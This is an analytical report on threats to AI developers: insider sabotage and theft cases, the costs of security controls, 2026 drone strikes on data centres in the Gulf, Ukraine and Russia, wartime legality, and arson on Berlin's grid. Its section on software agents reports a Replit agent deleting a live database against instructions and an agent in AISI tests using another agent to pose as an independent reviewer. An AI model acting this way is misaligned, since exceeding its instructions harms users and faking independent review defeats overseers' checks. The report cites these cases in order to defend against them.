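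Someone hired under a false identity is an attacker from the first day and can apply for whichever job gives the most useful access. Remote work makes this easier because the employer may never meet the person.

Senior managers are dangerous because they can authorise exceptions, so a control that a manager can waive alone gives no protection against that manager. A junior engineer who receives an unusual order from a vice-president will probably assume there is a good reason for it, and refusing may harm their career.

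### The ByteDance case

In 2021 Tian Keyu, a student, became an intern on the commercialisation technology team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The company alleges that in June and July 2024 he altered code to disrupt a research project's model training because he was unhappy with how the team shared its computing resources. It dismissed him that August.

ByteDance said nothing publicly until October, when rumours were spreading online. It then confirmed the dismissal but said claims that the incident had involved more than 8,000 accelerators and cost over $10 million were seriously exaggerated. It also denied that the incident had affected its official projects or other business, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

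In November the company sued Tian in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to Wang and Jin in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. Chinese companies often sue employees, but The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that a claim this large against an intern is unusual.

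The court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract, about 6% of the 8 million yuan the company had sought, and rejected its demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

Reports differ on whether he also lost his wages. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays a Bloomberg interview, lists the loss of all his pay separately from the 500,000 yuan. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years' pay plus some of the company's legal costs, which suggests the sum includes the pay. The judgment is unpublished.

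In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, Tian admitted stopping or freezing another intern's programs about five times in roughly ten days. He said he did it because the intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and stopping their programs, and complaints to the team's leader had changed nothing. He says he affected nobody else's research and was not short of accelerators himself.

A group of former colleagues replied with a much more serious account. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a commentary comparing the two versions, reports their claim that the sabotage lasted from March until the end of July. They say it first hit a small image-generation project and then Goku, a video-generation project to which ByteDance was giving more and more accelerators. Goku's training at first stopped every day or two, and later could hardly run for two or three hours at a time. At the worst stage,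 staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock.

The former colleagues also say that Tian sat in on the troubleshooting meetings. They say that on 30 July someone noticed strange code on one machine, and that the machine's records showed only its owner and Tian had logged in. Tian said he had been studying the code. The next day another colleague found suspicious programs in his personal folder, and the security team stepped in.

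Tian has admitted interfering, but the scale is still in dispute. No court has ruled on his colleagues' claims. Three of them signed with their real names, and 凤凰网科技 found public evidence that they had worked at ByteDance, which makes the document more credible. But large training runs often fail on their own, so exhausted colleagues could have blamed Tian for some ordinary faults. ByteDance had reason to play the damage down, but its own dates cover about two months, much longer than the ten days Tian admits to.

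### Two criminal convictions for sabotage

Davis Lu started working as a software developer for an Ohio-based company in 2007. After a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access, he began sabotaging the company's systems. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* describes code that crashed servers and a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account.

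On 9 September 2019 the company put Lu on leave and asked for his laptop. The kill switch went off automatically, affecting thousands of users around the world and costing the company hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and that August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The company did not develop AI, but the method would work against any organisation that lets one person put unreviewed code into a system everyone needs.

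A case more directly about AI ended in 2026. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes it as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to AI models. An engineer surnamed Wang worked in a company's AI drama department, which had moved its data to a new cluster. The company told the department's staff they were no longer allowed to use the old cluster, but Wang's login still worked.

On 3 September 2024 he logged in to the old cluster, started deleting everything in a folder belonging to the AI games department, and went home. The folder held the department's models and their training data. The deletion ran for more than 17 hours before anyone stopped it. It affected about 89 terabytes and stopped all the department's development projects.

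Wang received five years and ten months in prison and had to pay about 204,000 yuan in compensation. A court rejected his appeal on 26 June 2026. The report mentions neither a motive nor any link to a state. If the deletion ran at a steady rate, an alarm that stopped it after an hour would have limited the damage to about 5 terabytes.

### Insiders who wanted secrets or money

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took information but did not disrupt the company's systems. Prosecutors said he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. During this period a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China.

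In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge overturned the espionage counts in August because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding's sentence was one day less than a year in prison, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

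Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of planning any damage, though stolen files like these could help a saboteur.

North Korea has placed thousands of remote technology workers in foreign companies under false or stolen identities, mainly to earn money for its government. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who helped such workers pass as Americans, to eight and a half years in prison. Her part of the scheme involved 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million.

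The security company KnowBe4 disclosed in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its internal AI team. He had passed a background check and four video interviews. KnowBe4's security software detected malware loading on his laptop soon after it arrived, and the company says he got no access to its systems.

These workers usually have good reason to avoid sabotage, because it would end their salary. But the FBI warned in January 2025 that workers whose employers had discovered them were demanding payment and threatening to publish stolen code. US prosecutors also accuse one worker of altering his employer's code to steal about $740,000 in cryptocurrency. North Korea could order a worker with such access to damage a system, but there is little public evidence that it has.

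### What the cases show about rival states

No state has been publicly proven to have directed an insider to sabotage an AI developer. Lu and Tian had grievances at work, Wang's motive is unknown, and the North Korean workers wanted money. Ding's case is the most closely tied to a rival state's interests, but the espionage charges against him failed.

The lack of a proven case is only modest evidence that states aren't using insiders for sabotage. Companies have little reason to publicise an attack by their own staff, and ByteDance commented only after rumours had spread. A victim may also mistake sabotage for faulty hardware. Even if investigators caught someone, they would still have to prove that a government was behind the attack. Ding's case shows how hard that can be, even with a named suspect, hundreds of files and a full trial.

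States may also prefer to use a well-placed insider for theft rather than sabotage. An agent can copy research for years, but sabotage may start an investigation that exposes them. This preference could change quickly in a crisis, when slowing a rival matters more than learning from it.

The ByteDance case is therefore most useful as evidence of what an insider can do. If the former colleagues are right, one intern held back an important project for months, and a trained agent with a government's help could presumably do at least as much. If Tian is right, he only stopped one colleague's programs a few times, a nuisance to a company of ByteDance's size.

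### Controls and what they cost

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their work requires. If, hypothetically, one employee in 1,000 would do harm, willingly or under pressure, and 500 people can change the training code, the chance that at least one of them would do harm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. If only 20 people can change it, the chance is about 2%. The benefit of a smaller group doesn't depend on the exact rate. Least privilege also slows research, because researchers have to request access to other teams' data and code, and some useful experiments may never happen.

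With two-person approval, a second person must agree before a risky change takes effect. A careful reviewer would probably have asked why Lu's code checked whether his own account was active. If a team makes 200 changes a day and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews add up to 50 hours a day, the work of about six engineers. Developers can save money by requiring a second person's approval only for the most dangerous actions, such as deleting checkpoints or changing the code of a large run.

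Approval by a second person fails if that person doesn't read the change, or if one attacker controls both accounts, as happened at LiteLLM in October 2026. Attackers can also coerce two people at once, as the Belfast gang did. The approval rule should also apply to executives, and any emergency exception should be reported immediately to someone who doesn't work for the manager who made it.

Separation of duties divides a sensitive process between people with different access. For example, an engineer who runs training but cannot alter or delete the backups might sabotage the current run, but could not destroy the copies needed to restore it. This requires more staff, which is a much heavier burden for a start-up with ten engineers than for Google.

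Logs record who did what and when. According to the former colleagues, login records at ByteDance narrowed the list of suspects to two people within a day of the discovery. Administrators shouldn't be able to alter the logs of their own actions, because they may be the ones under investigation. Unless someone reads the logs or sets alarms on them, they will help only after the damage is done. Close monitoring can make staff feel distrusted, so companies should tell them what is recorded and limit who can see it.

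Vetting checks a person's identity, history and connections before they get sensitive access. It can take weeks, and good candidates may accept another job in the meantime. It also misses many threats. Someone using a stolen identity passed KnowBe4's background check, and Edward Snowden held a top-secret clearance when he copied the NSA's documents. Meeting remote recruits in person would stop many false identities, but no check at hiring can predict a grievance that develops years later.

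Supporting staff is cheap by comparison. Tian says colleagues had complained about the other intern and nobody dealt with it. His account may be self-serving, but a fair way to settle disputes over accelerators would help any laboratory. Employees also need someone they can tell about a bribe or threat without losing their jobs. The Tesla case shows how valuable such a report can be, although a few cases can't show how much sabotage such support prevents.

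Removing access promptly would have stopped Wang, whose company told its staff to keep out of the old cluster but left his login working. Doing this as soon as someone changes role or leaves takes little effort. Lu's case shows that the moment of removal can be dangerous if code depends on the departing person's account. Companies should therefore check for such dependencies during normal code review and have a second administrator ready to restore service.

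### Whether vetting becomes suspicion by nationality

Vetting meant to guard against foreign states can easily end up targeting foreigners in general. The main American precedent is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018 to pursue Chinese economic espionage. Critics said it led investigators to treat scientists of Chinese origin as suspects over incomplete paperwork. Prosecutors charged the MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The Biden administration ended the initiative in 2022 but said it would pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways, according to The Wire China.

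Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities and reported in 2023 that 61% had thought about leaving the country. The respondents were not a random sample, so worried researchers may be over-represented. Even a much lower figure would matter to AI developers, because the think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Driving many of them away would slow American AI research, and some would go to work for its rivals.

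Supporters of strict vetting reply that the risk from states varies from person to person. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and the Chinese government can put pressure on relatives who live there. They argue that an employer that ignores this leaves its staff to face the pressure alone.

This reply justifies asking about exposure to coercion, but not excluding people by nationality. The risk depends on someone's circumstances, such as where their family lives, and debt or blackmail can make a citizen just as vulnerable. Screening by nationality would not have helped find the saboteurs at ByteDance and Wang's company, which are both Chinese. It might also have kept out the Tesla employee who protected the company by reporting the bribe, whom press reports described as a Russian speaker without US citizenship.

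A fairer policy applies the same checks to everyone with the same access, gives people a chance to explain or appeal, and offers help to anyone under pressure. It will still miss some recruited agents. Limits on access are a better main defence because they work whoever the insider is.

### Software agents with staff access

AI developers now give software agents access that only employees used to have, including permission to write code and run experiments. An agent can do harm by mistake, or because an attacker has stolen its credentials or fed it malicious instructions. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database despite being told to change nothing.

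Agents' credentials therefore need the same limits as staff credentials. Each agent should have its own account, with access only to what its current task requires, and that access should expire when the task ends. If several agents share one key, nobody can tell from the logs which one made a change, and anyone who steals the key gets all of their access. LiteLLM's unrevoked master key shows that companies can forget to remove a program's access, as Wang's employer forgot to remove his.

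When an action needs a second person's approval, a second agent's approval should not count. In AISI's tests, an agent used another agent to pose as an independent reviewer, and even without deception, two copies of the same model may make the same mistake. Requiring a human to approve deletions and changes to training code gives up some of the speed that makes agents attractive, so developers in a hurry will be tempted to drop the requirement.

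## Military strikes on data centres

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres with drones, in wars they were already fighting, whereas nobody has proven that a state directed any of the insiders who sabotaged AI projects. Most of the data centres hit ran ordinary cloud and internet services, so the strikes are better evidence of how data and buildings survive an attack than of how an AI programme does.

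### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against Gulf states, including some that host American bases. At about 4.30 pm on 1 March, objects hit an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the UAE and started a fire. IBTimes Singapore's *Amazon's Cloud Data AWS Facility in UAE Reports Outage* says the fire department shut off the site's power, including its generators, while putting out the fire.

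Amazon did not at first link the damage to Iran. About a day and a half after first reporting problems, it said drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The buildings had structural damage and had lost power, and firefighting had caused water damage in some. The technology news site The Stack thought this was the first military attack on a data centre belonging to one of the largest cloud companies.

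Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power supply and network connections. The zones in a region are within about 100 kilometres of each other. If a fire or power cut disables one zone, a customer with copies in another can carry on. The UAE region has three zones, and the first strikes cut power to two of them. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

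The Center for Strategic and International Studies judges in *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* that the strikes did moderate damage but extensively disrupted banking and consumer services. At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to its UAE cloud region to take several more months, listed 37 services there as disrupted and had stopped billing customers, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

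On 15 September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of the three UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what Amazon's multi-zone services are designed to withstand. Customers who kept copies in separate Bahrain zones, but not in another region, could therefore still have lost their data.

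The March drones may not have caused all of that loss. *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site months later and that Iranian state media claimed the site had been destroyed.

Iran's threats extended beyond Amazon's cloud. According to The Week's *Data centers*, Iran published a list of "potential targets" that included offices and infrastructure belonging to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other American companies. The inclusion of ordinary offices suggests a campaign against American technology companies generally rather than an attempt to slow AI. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

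CSIS reports that a strike on 11 March also hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres

A Russian attack damaged an important data centre in Kyiv on 2 July. Anatolii Frolenkov, a representative of an internet exchange, says in *Russia's latest target* (The Kyiv Independent) that the strikes became systematic in September. On 23 September drones hit several of the city's data centres, and about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet problems.

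One of the strikes destroyed the data centre that housed the Ukrainian servers of MiroHost, a web-hosting company. About 95% of its customers were unaffected because their websites ran on servers abroad. The next day MiroHost's founder, Oleksandr Olshansky, said in RBC-Ukraine's *На п'ятий рік війни влаштовувати паніку пізно* that about 150 of his 20,000 to 25,000 customers were still without service. Most of them had not moved or copied their systems.

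Another hosting company, ITLDC, decided that its damaged Kyiv site was too unsafe to reopen soon. ITLDC's *UA2.IEV* describes how it moved customers to its other data centres. About 70% of the virtual servers on its newest type of storage were running again after two days, and everything on its current platform was running after five. Customers who rented a whole physical server got a replacement elsewhere, but engineers could retrieve data from the old disks only where the equipment and the building were safe enough.

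More strikes followed that week. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that an attack on 25 September damaged a Datagroup data centre, though the company said its services continued from backup sites. A strike the next day forced a Cosmonova data centre to shut down and interrupted several television channels.

Russia's defence ministry said it was attacking data centres because they process and transmit intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. On 27 September it also posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox", which sounds more like a threat to people's internet access than a military reason for the strikes.

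The attacks have continued. CNews's *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) lists strikes on a bank's data centre in Kyiv in early October and on a data centre in Dnipro on the night of 1–2 December. Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine* reports a strike on an MKM Telecom data centre at an undisclosed location. These reports rely on the Russian ministry's statements, and the extent of the damage in Dnipro is unknown.

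### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

Ukrainian drones hit three data centres owned by Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, within four days. Yandex has five large data centres. The drones struck Sasovo on the night of 7–8 October, Kaluga the following night and Vladimir on the night of 10–11 October. A fire at Sasovo shut down the whole site. The strikes disrupted email, payments and maps across Russia, as well as Yandex's taxi and food-delivery services.

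Yandex restored its services in stages. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» сообщил о сохранности суперкомпьютеров после атак ВСУ* (2026) reports that Yandex's advertising service regained its main functions on 20 October. By 23 October, engineers had restored access to 90.47% of the data customers kept on the company's cloud and moved some of it to a new site that opened that day.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* that Yandex confirmed the permanent loss of 2.84% of customer data and changed its default backup settings. If both percentages have the same base, about 9.5% of the data was still missing on 23 October, and just under a third of that is permanently lost. The 2.84% figure doesn't measure how many customers lost data or how important the data was.

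On 14 October drones hit a data centre at Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main rival in AI. The bank confirmed the attack and said all its services were working normally. The reason may simply be that few services depended on the site, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as still under construction. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, quotes a military blogger who saw the lack of disruption as proof that a company can protect its property. Sberbank has not said how badly the strike damaged the building.

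### Whether AI was the target

Reuters described the strikes on Yandex and Sberbank as "appearing to target" Russia's ambitions in AI. Ukraine said it was responding to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres.

The choice of sites gives some support to the first view. Two of the three Yandex sites housed all of the company's supercomputers, which train its AI models. Balakovo was due to house Russia's biggest supercomputer from 2027. Yandex and Sberbank produce Russia's two leading families of language models, so a planner who wanted to hold back Russian AI would probably target them.

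But someone who wanted to disrupt daily life would choose them too. Kaluga is Yandex's largest data centre and is not known to have housed a supercomputer. Balakovo is the largest in Russia. The timing also fits retaliation, since the first Yandex strike came about two weeks after the 23 September attacks on Kyiv. The day after those attacks, Olshansky predicted that Ukraine would respond and pointed out that Moscow had data centres too.

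Retaliation is therefore the better-supported motive, though it doesn't rule out an interest in AI. Ukraine could have decided to retaliate in kind and then picked the sites where the damage would be hardest to repair. Without internal Ukrainian documents, outsiders can't tell how much AI influenced the choice. The case that AI was the target is weaker still for the Iranian and Russian strikes, because the reasons the attackers gave publicly concerned American companies and Ukrainian military communications.

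The strikes also did little to change international competition in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations expects a minimal effect because Russia was already far behind. Sberbank estimates that Russia lags the United States and China by up to nine months, while a Kremlin-aligned university estimates three to five years. Yandex's published specifications list about 3,800 accelerators across its three supercomputers, all of a model that Nvidia introduced in 2020. The largest American training runs use around 100,000 newer accelerators.

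### What happened to Yandex's supercomputers

Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), an article from the Russian science publication T-invariant, quotes early assessments by four computing specialists, who were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. One reason was that Yandex cooled its servers with filtered outside air, so smoke from a fire could have carried soot onto the circuit boards, where it can cause short circuits and corrosion. Cleaning the machines could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages.

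The prediction about replacement is plausible. In September, before the strikes, Sberbank's chief executive had said that the difficulty of buying modern GPUs was the biggest reason for Russia's lag. Mikhail Klimarev, an IT expert, told Reuters that Russia still imports such equipment, but at high prices and through intermediaries willing to risk sanctions. By 22 October, Fortune had put the idea of a lasting setback in a headline, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026).

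On 26 October Yandex said all three supercomputers were unharmed. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that the company had moved them to safer places, while Vedomosti reports that it planned to. Yandex said it would use the machines to train language models "once brought back online", so they were still offline 18 days after the first strike.

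No independent inspection of the machines has been published. The specialists reasoned from the design of the buildings without examining the hardware. Yandex knows the condition of the hardware but has strong reasons to reassure customers and investors. Reports still disagreed in November, when Udinmwen's article described the supercomputers as damaged. The company might also be telling the truth about the accelerators but omitting damage to cabling, storage or cooling equipment.

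Yandex's statement is a good reason not to treat the October forecast as established fact, but it doesn't show that the supercomputers suffered no losses. The firmest conclusion is that the strikes took all three out of use for at least two weeks. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) takes a middle position, treating the attacks as a further problem for an industry already short of chips and electricity. Proof that the machines are running at full capacity again, or a new Yandex model that clearly needed them, would be better evidence of recovery.

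### Why backups decided the outcome

How much customers lost depended more on where copies of their data were kept than on how badly the building was damaged. Nearly all of MiroHost's customers carried on after its data centre was destroyed, while Amazon's customers in Bahrain could lose data even if they had copied it to a second building.

| Operator | Where its reserves were | Interruption | Data reported lost for good |
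|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE | Other zones in the region | Months | Data held only in one of three zones |
| Amazon, Bahrain | Other zones in the region | Whole region offline from April | Data held only in the region |
| MiroHost | Poland, Czechia and Slovakia | About one customer in 20 affected | Not disclosed |
| ITLDC | Separate storage and other data centres | Up to five days on its current platform | Not disclosed |
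| Datagroup | Backup sites | None, according to the company | None reported |
| Yandex | Its other data centres | Days to weeks | 2.84% of customer data |
| Sberbank | Not disclosed | None, according to the company | None reported |

Amazon's zones are far enough apart that one fire or flood is unlikely to reach two of them, but an enemy with drones can attack both. Three Yandex sites were all damaged even though they were more than 200 kilometres apart. MiroHost's spare servers were useful mainly because they were in countries Russia was not attacking, rather than because they were far away.

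MiroHost effectively doubled its computing capacity to prepare for an attack, at heavy cost, Chris Stokel-Walker reports in *Scientific American*. Cloud companies already let customers spread their work between distant regions, but many customers don't because it costs more and is harder to set up. Doug Madory, an internet analyst quoted in the article, says such systems can be resilient in theory but often aren't in practice.

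A backup also has to be usable elsewhere. ITLDC kept quick copies inside the Kyiv data centre, which would have helped if one server had failed but were no use once the building closed. It recovered from a second set, kept on separate storage systems. Even then, its engineers had to convert the older virtual servers, under 5% of the total, by hand because their backup format did not work with the new platform. The company recommends that customers regularly test whether they can restore their data and check beforehand who would do it if the usual administrator were unavailable.

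Many customers never change their default settings, so a cloud company that stores a copy at another site unless the customer refuses will protect even those who never considered a drone strike. Yandex changed its backup settings after the attacks, which suggests that it learned this from them, though someone will have to pay for the extra copies.

An AI developer can follow only part of MiroHost's example. It can cheaply keep copies of its weights and training data abroad, but a second set of accelerators could cost billions of dollars. Storing the weights abroad also creates another place where a spy could steal them, and export rules may limit where a company can send them.

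UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad* reports that Russian companies are looking for reserve data centres abroad, with interest in Kazakhstan and Belarus. The outlet is backed by the Ukrainian government, which has an interest in presenting the strikes as effective, but looking abroad is a sensible response. Soon after the Gulf strikes, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) had recommended in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* that data centres be dispersed and officially designated as critical infrastructure.

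### Hardening and defence against drones

Most security standards for data centres are designed to keep intruders out and barely address attacks from the air. Stokel-Walker cites some cheaper improvements suggested by Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which advises on data-centre reliability. Operators can build screens around exposed equipment such as generators and ventilation units, and hang nets or covers to make the site harder to observe from above. Radar, cameras and radio sensors can warn them of approaching drones.

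A warning gives staff time to reach shelter, but the operator may not be able to stop the drone. Aviation law in most countries forbids companies from jamming drones or shooting them down without official permission. Jamming also doesn't work on some new drones because they transmit no control signals. A company that wants active defence therefore needs help from the state, which may have too few weapons to protect data centres as well as its power stations and cities.

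Olshansky doubts that physical protection can work in a war zone. He says that no fire-suppression system is designed for a direct hit from a bomb, missile or drone, and that real safety might require building deep underground, which he considers unrealistic. Screens and nets may still be worthwhile against small drones and fragments, but they would do much less against cruise missiles like those that reportedly hit the Bahrain site.

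Russia's digital ministry sent out its own recommendations in October, in a document apparently dated the 21st, a week after the strike on Balakovo. According to TechRadar's *Ryssland vill kamouflera sina datacenter för att skydda dem mot bombningar*, which relies on the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the document suggests drone nets, jammers, camouflage, blast protection and moving some facilities underground. It classifies data centres as strategic, economic or corporate. The measures for each category have not been made public.

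An investment director at the firm KAMA FLOW, not the ministry, made the often-repeated estimate that such protection adds 5 to 10% to the cost of a site. He compared this with losing 87% of the site's value and months of operation. On those figures, protection that costs 5% of the site's value is worth buying if it reduces the chance of such a loss by about 6 percentage points over the life of the building, and protection that costs 10% if it reduces the chance by about 11.5 points. Such protection may be a good investment in western Russia, where drones hit three of Yandex's five large sites in four days. It would be hard to justify in a country at peace, where the chance of a strike may already be well below 6%.

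The estimate also covers screens, nets, sensors and backup connections. It probably does not cover putting a data centre underground, which would add far more to the cost. Russian companies have another reason to spend the money, because an August 2026 decree allows the state to take over the administration of poorly protected facilities.

The UAE faces a harder choice because it had hoped to attract foreign companies with huge sites above ground. Its AI campus, Stargate UAE, was originally planned to cover about ten square miles, and Iran has threatened it by name. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was revising the plan after the attacks. Tom's Hardware reports that officials have raised the possibility of building data centres underground, and that drone defences are another option.

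OpenAI was expected to use one of the campus's planned five gigawatts, but it had not signed a lease by September, more than a year after the announcement. Iran's strikes did not hit the campus, but they probably made the decision to sign harder and may have helped delay that gigawatt of AI capacity. Large leases can also stall for many other reasons.

### When the law allows an attack

The law of armed conflict protects civilian objects and allows attacks only on military objectives. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), applies the standard definition of a military objective to data centres. A data centre becomes a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

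The definition comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which Russia and Ukraine are parties. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, but the definition is widely accepted as customary law that binds every state.

A building that serves both civilians and soldiers can pass these tests. If an army uses a commercial cloud to process satellite images, the data centre running that work may be a lawful target even if most of its customers are shops and hospitals. Those customers may not know that the army uses the same building. "Purpose" means intended future use, so a site still under construction may also be a lawful target if it is intended for military use.

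An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Cutting a hospital off from its records or disabling an air-raid warning could therefore count heavily against an attack. Lawyers disagree about whether the loss of civilian data counts as damage in itself or only when it leads to injury or physical damage. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, for example by choosing a different target that offers a similar military advantage.

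UNIDIR argues that backups should not affect whether destroying a data centre is judged to offer a military advantage. On this view, a government can't make a military data centre immune from attack by keeping a copy of its systems elsewhere. Backups do affect the expected harm to civilians, because fewer people suffer if their services continue. A company that backs up its civilian services may therefore make an attack on its data centre easier to justify.

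The main dispute over the Ukrainian sites is about what they were used for. Russia says New-Telco, one of the data centres it hit on 23 September, carried internet traffic for Ukraine's defence ministry, and that another, United DC, served the security agencies. The Kyiv Independent notes that nobody could independently verify these claims. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, replied that the sites were critical civilian infrastructure that people need for warnings about missiles and drones, and were "not a military target".

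Both descriptions could be accurate, since one data centre can carry air-raid warnings and military messages. The outcome then depends on how much the army relied on the site and what else the attacker could have done. If there is real doubt whether a normally civilian building is contributing to military action, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that it isn't.

The protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Ukraine couldn't lawfully strike Yandex just because Russia had struck Ukrainian companies. It would have to show that each site contributed to Russia's military action. Likewise, the buildings of the American companies on Iran's list aren't military objectives just because their owners come from an enemy country. The data centre at Balakovo takes its power from a nearby nuclear plant, and the protocol also forbids attacks near such plants if they could release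 radiation and cause severe civilian losses. No damage was reported at that plant or at a neighbouring hydroelectric one.

A data centre that trains AI models is less clearly a military objective than one that processes intelligence. Training a model built for the army could make it one, but training a chatbot that might someday be useful to the army is a much weaker reason. The United States accepts attacks on economic activity that sustains a war. Under this view, a leading AI company might be a target because of the money it earns. Most other governments and legal scholars reject this view because it could make almost any large business a target.

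Governments and cloud companies can reduce the danger to civilians by running military work in separate buildings, away from cities. The protocol requires states to take such precautions where feasible. But separate buildings cost more and are easier for an enemy to identify, and armed forces use commercial clouds partly to avoid building their own.

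## Arson and attacks on power, cooling and cables

A data centre in a country at peace is unlikely to be hit by a drone, but an attacker can still shut it down without going inside. It needs electricity, cooling and network links, and much of the equipment that provides them is outside its fence and belongs to other companies.

### What backup systems protect against

When the grid fails, a data centre's batteries take over immediately. They cover brief disturbances or keep the machines running until a generator starts, according to *Incident Review* by NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid. In practice, the batteries last for minutes. Some data centres instead use a spinning flywheel, which supplies power until a diesel engine takes over.

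Generators commonly have enough fuel on site for a day or two and can run longer if deliveries continue. A site drawing 100 megawatts would burn roughly 650,000 litres of diesel a day, or about 20 road tankers, so refuelling one of the largest AI sites during a long blackout would be very difficult. Generators also need looking after. *How data center pros handle a snow day* (Hurley, 2026) describes technicians in North Carolina who slept at work during a snowstorm and inspected the equipment every hour. When the fuel in one line began to thicken in the cold, they restarted the generator to get it flowing.

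Some operators don't install backup generators for the accelerators that train models, because a training run can restart from a checkpoint. This saves money and is sensible where outages are short, but a five-day blackout would delay the run by at least five days.

Spare chillers and pumps protect against the failure of one machine, as long as the others can carry the load. They don't help if a mistake affects the whole cooling system, and staff then have only minutes before the accelerators overheat.

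A data centre with cables on several routes can stay connected indefinitely after one break, if the routes are really separate and the remaining cables have enough capacity. Losing every outside link would immediately cut users off from the models running there. A training run in one building might continue for some time, since its chips communicate over an internal network, but a run spread over several sites would stall.

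When one of a site's power supplies fails, the others can't always replace it. In March 2025 a transformer fire at a nearby substation closed London's Heathrow Airport, affecting 1,350 flights. The International Energy Agency notes that the airport had three supply routes but still lost power.

### Arson on the Berlin grid

On 3 January 2026 arsonists destroyed high-voltage cables in south-west Berlin. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* reports that about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses lost power. The grid operator reconnected roughly 10,000 households within a day, but most of the others had no power until 7 January. It was reportedly the city's longest blackout since the Second World War.

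Many homes had no heating in freezing weather, and mobile phone networks failed in some districts. Repairs were slow partly because technicians had to replace cables buried in frozen soil, according to CBS News' *Berlin mayor calls left-wing arson attack behind massive power outage terrorism*.

The Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group), a name that left-wing extremists have used for attacks since 2011, claimed responsibility in a statement that police considered credible. The group said it was attacking the fossil fuel economy, objected to the energy that AI data centres use, and wanted to cut off wealthy neighbourhoods. The people who suffered were mostly residents with no connection to AI. In July an expert commission called the fire a terrorist attack, though its report did not cover the motive or the total cost, according to Internetua.

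Four months earlier, in September 2025, a similar arson attack in the south-east of the city cut off power to about 50,000 customers, some for around 60 hours. According to an anonymous statement, the intended target was a technology park whose companies worked in fields including robotics, AI and defence.

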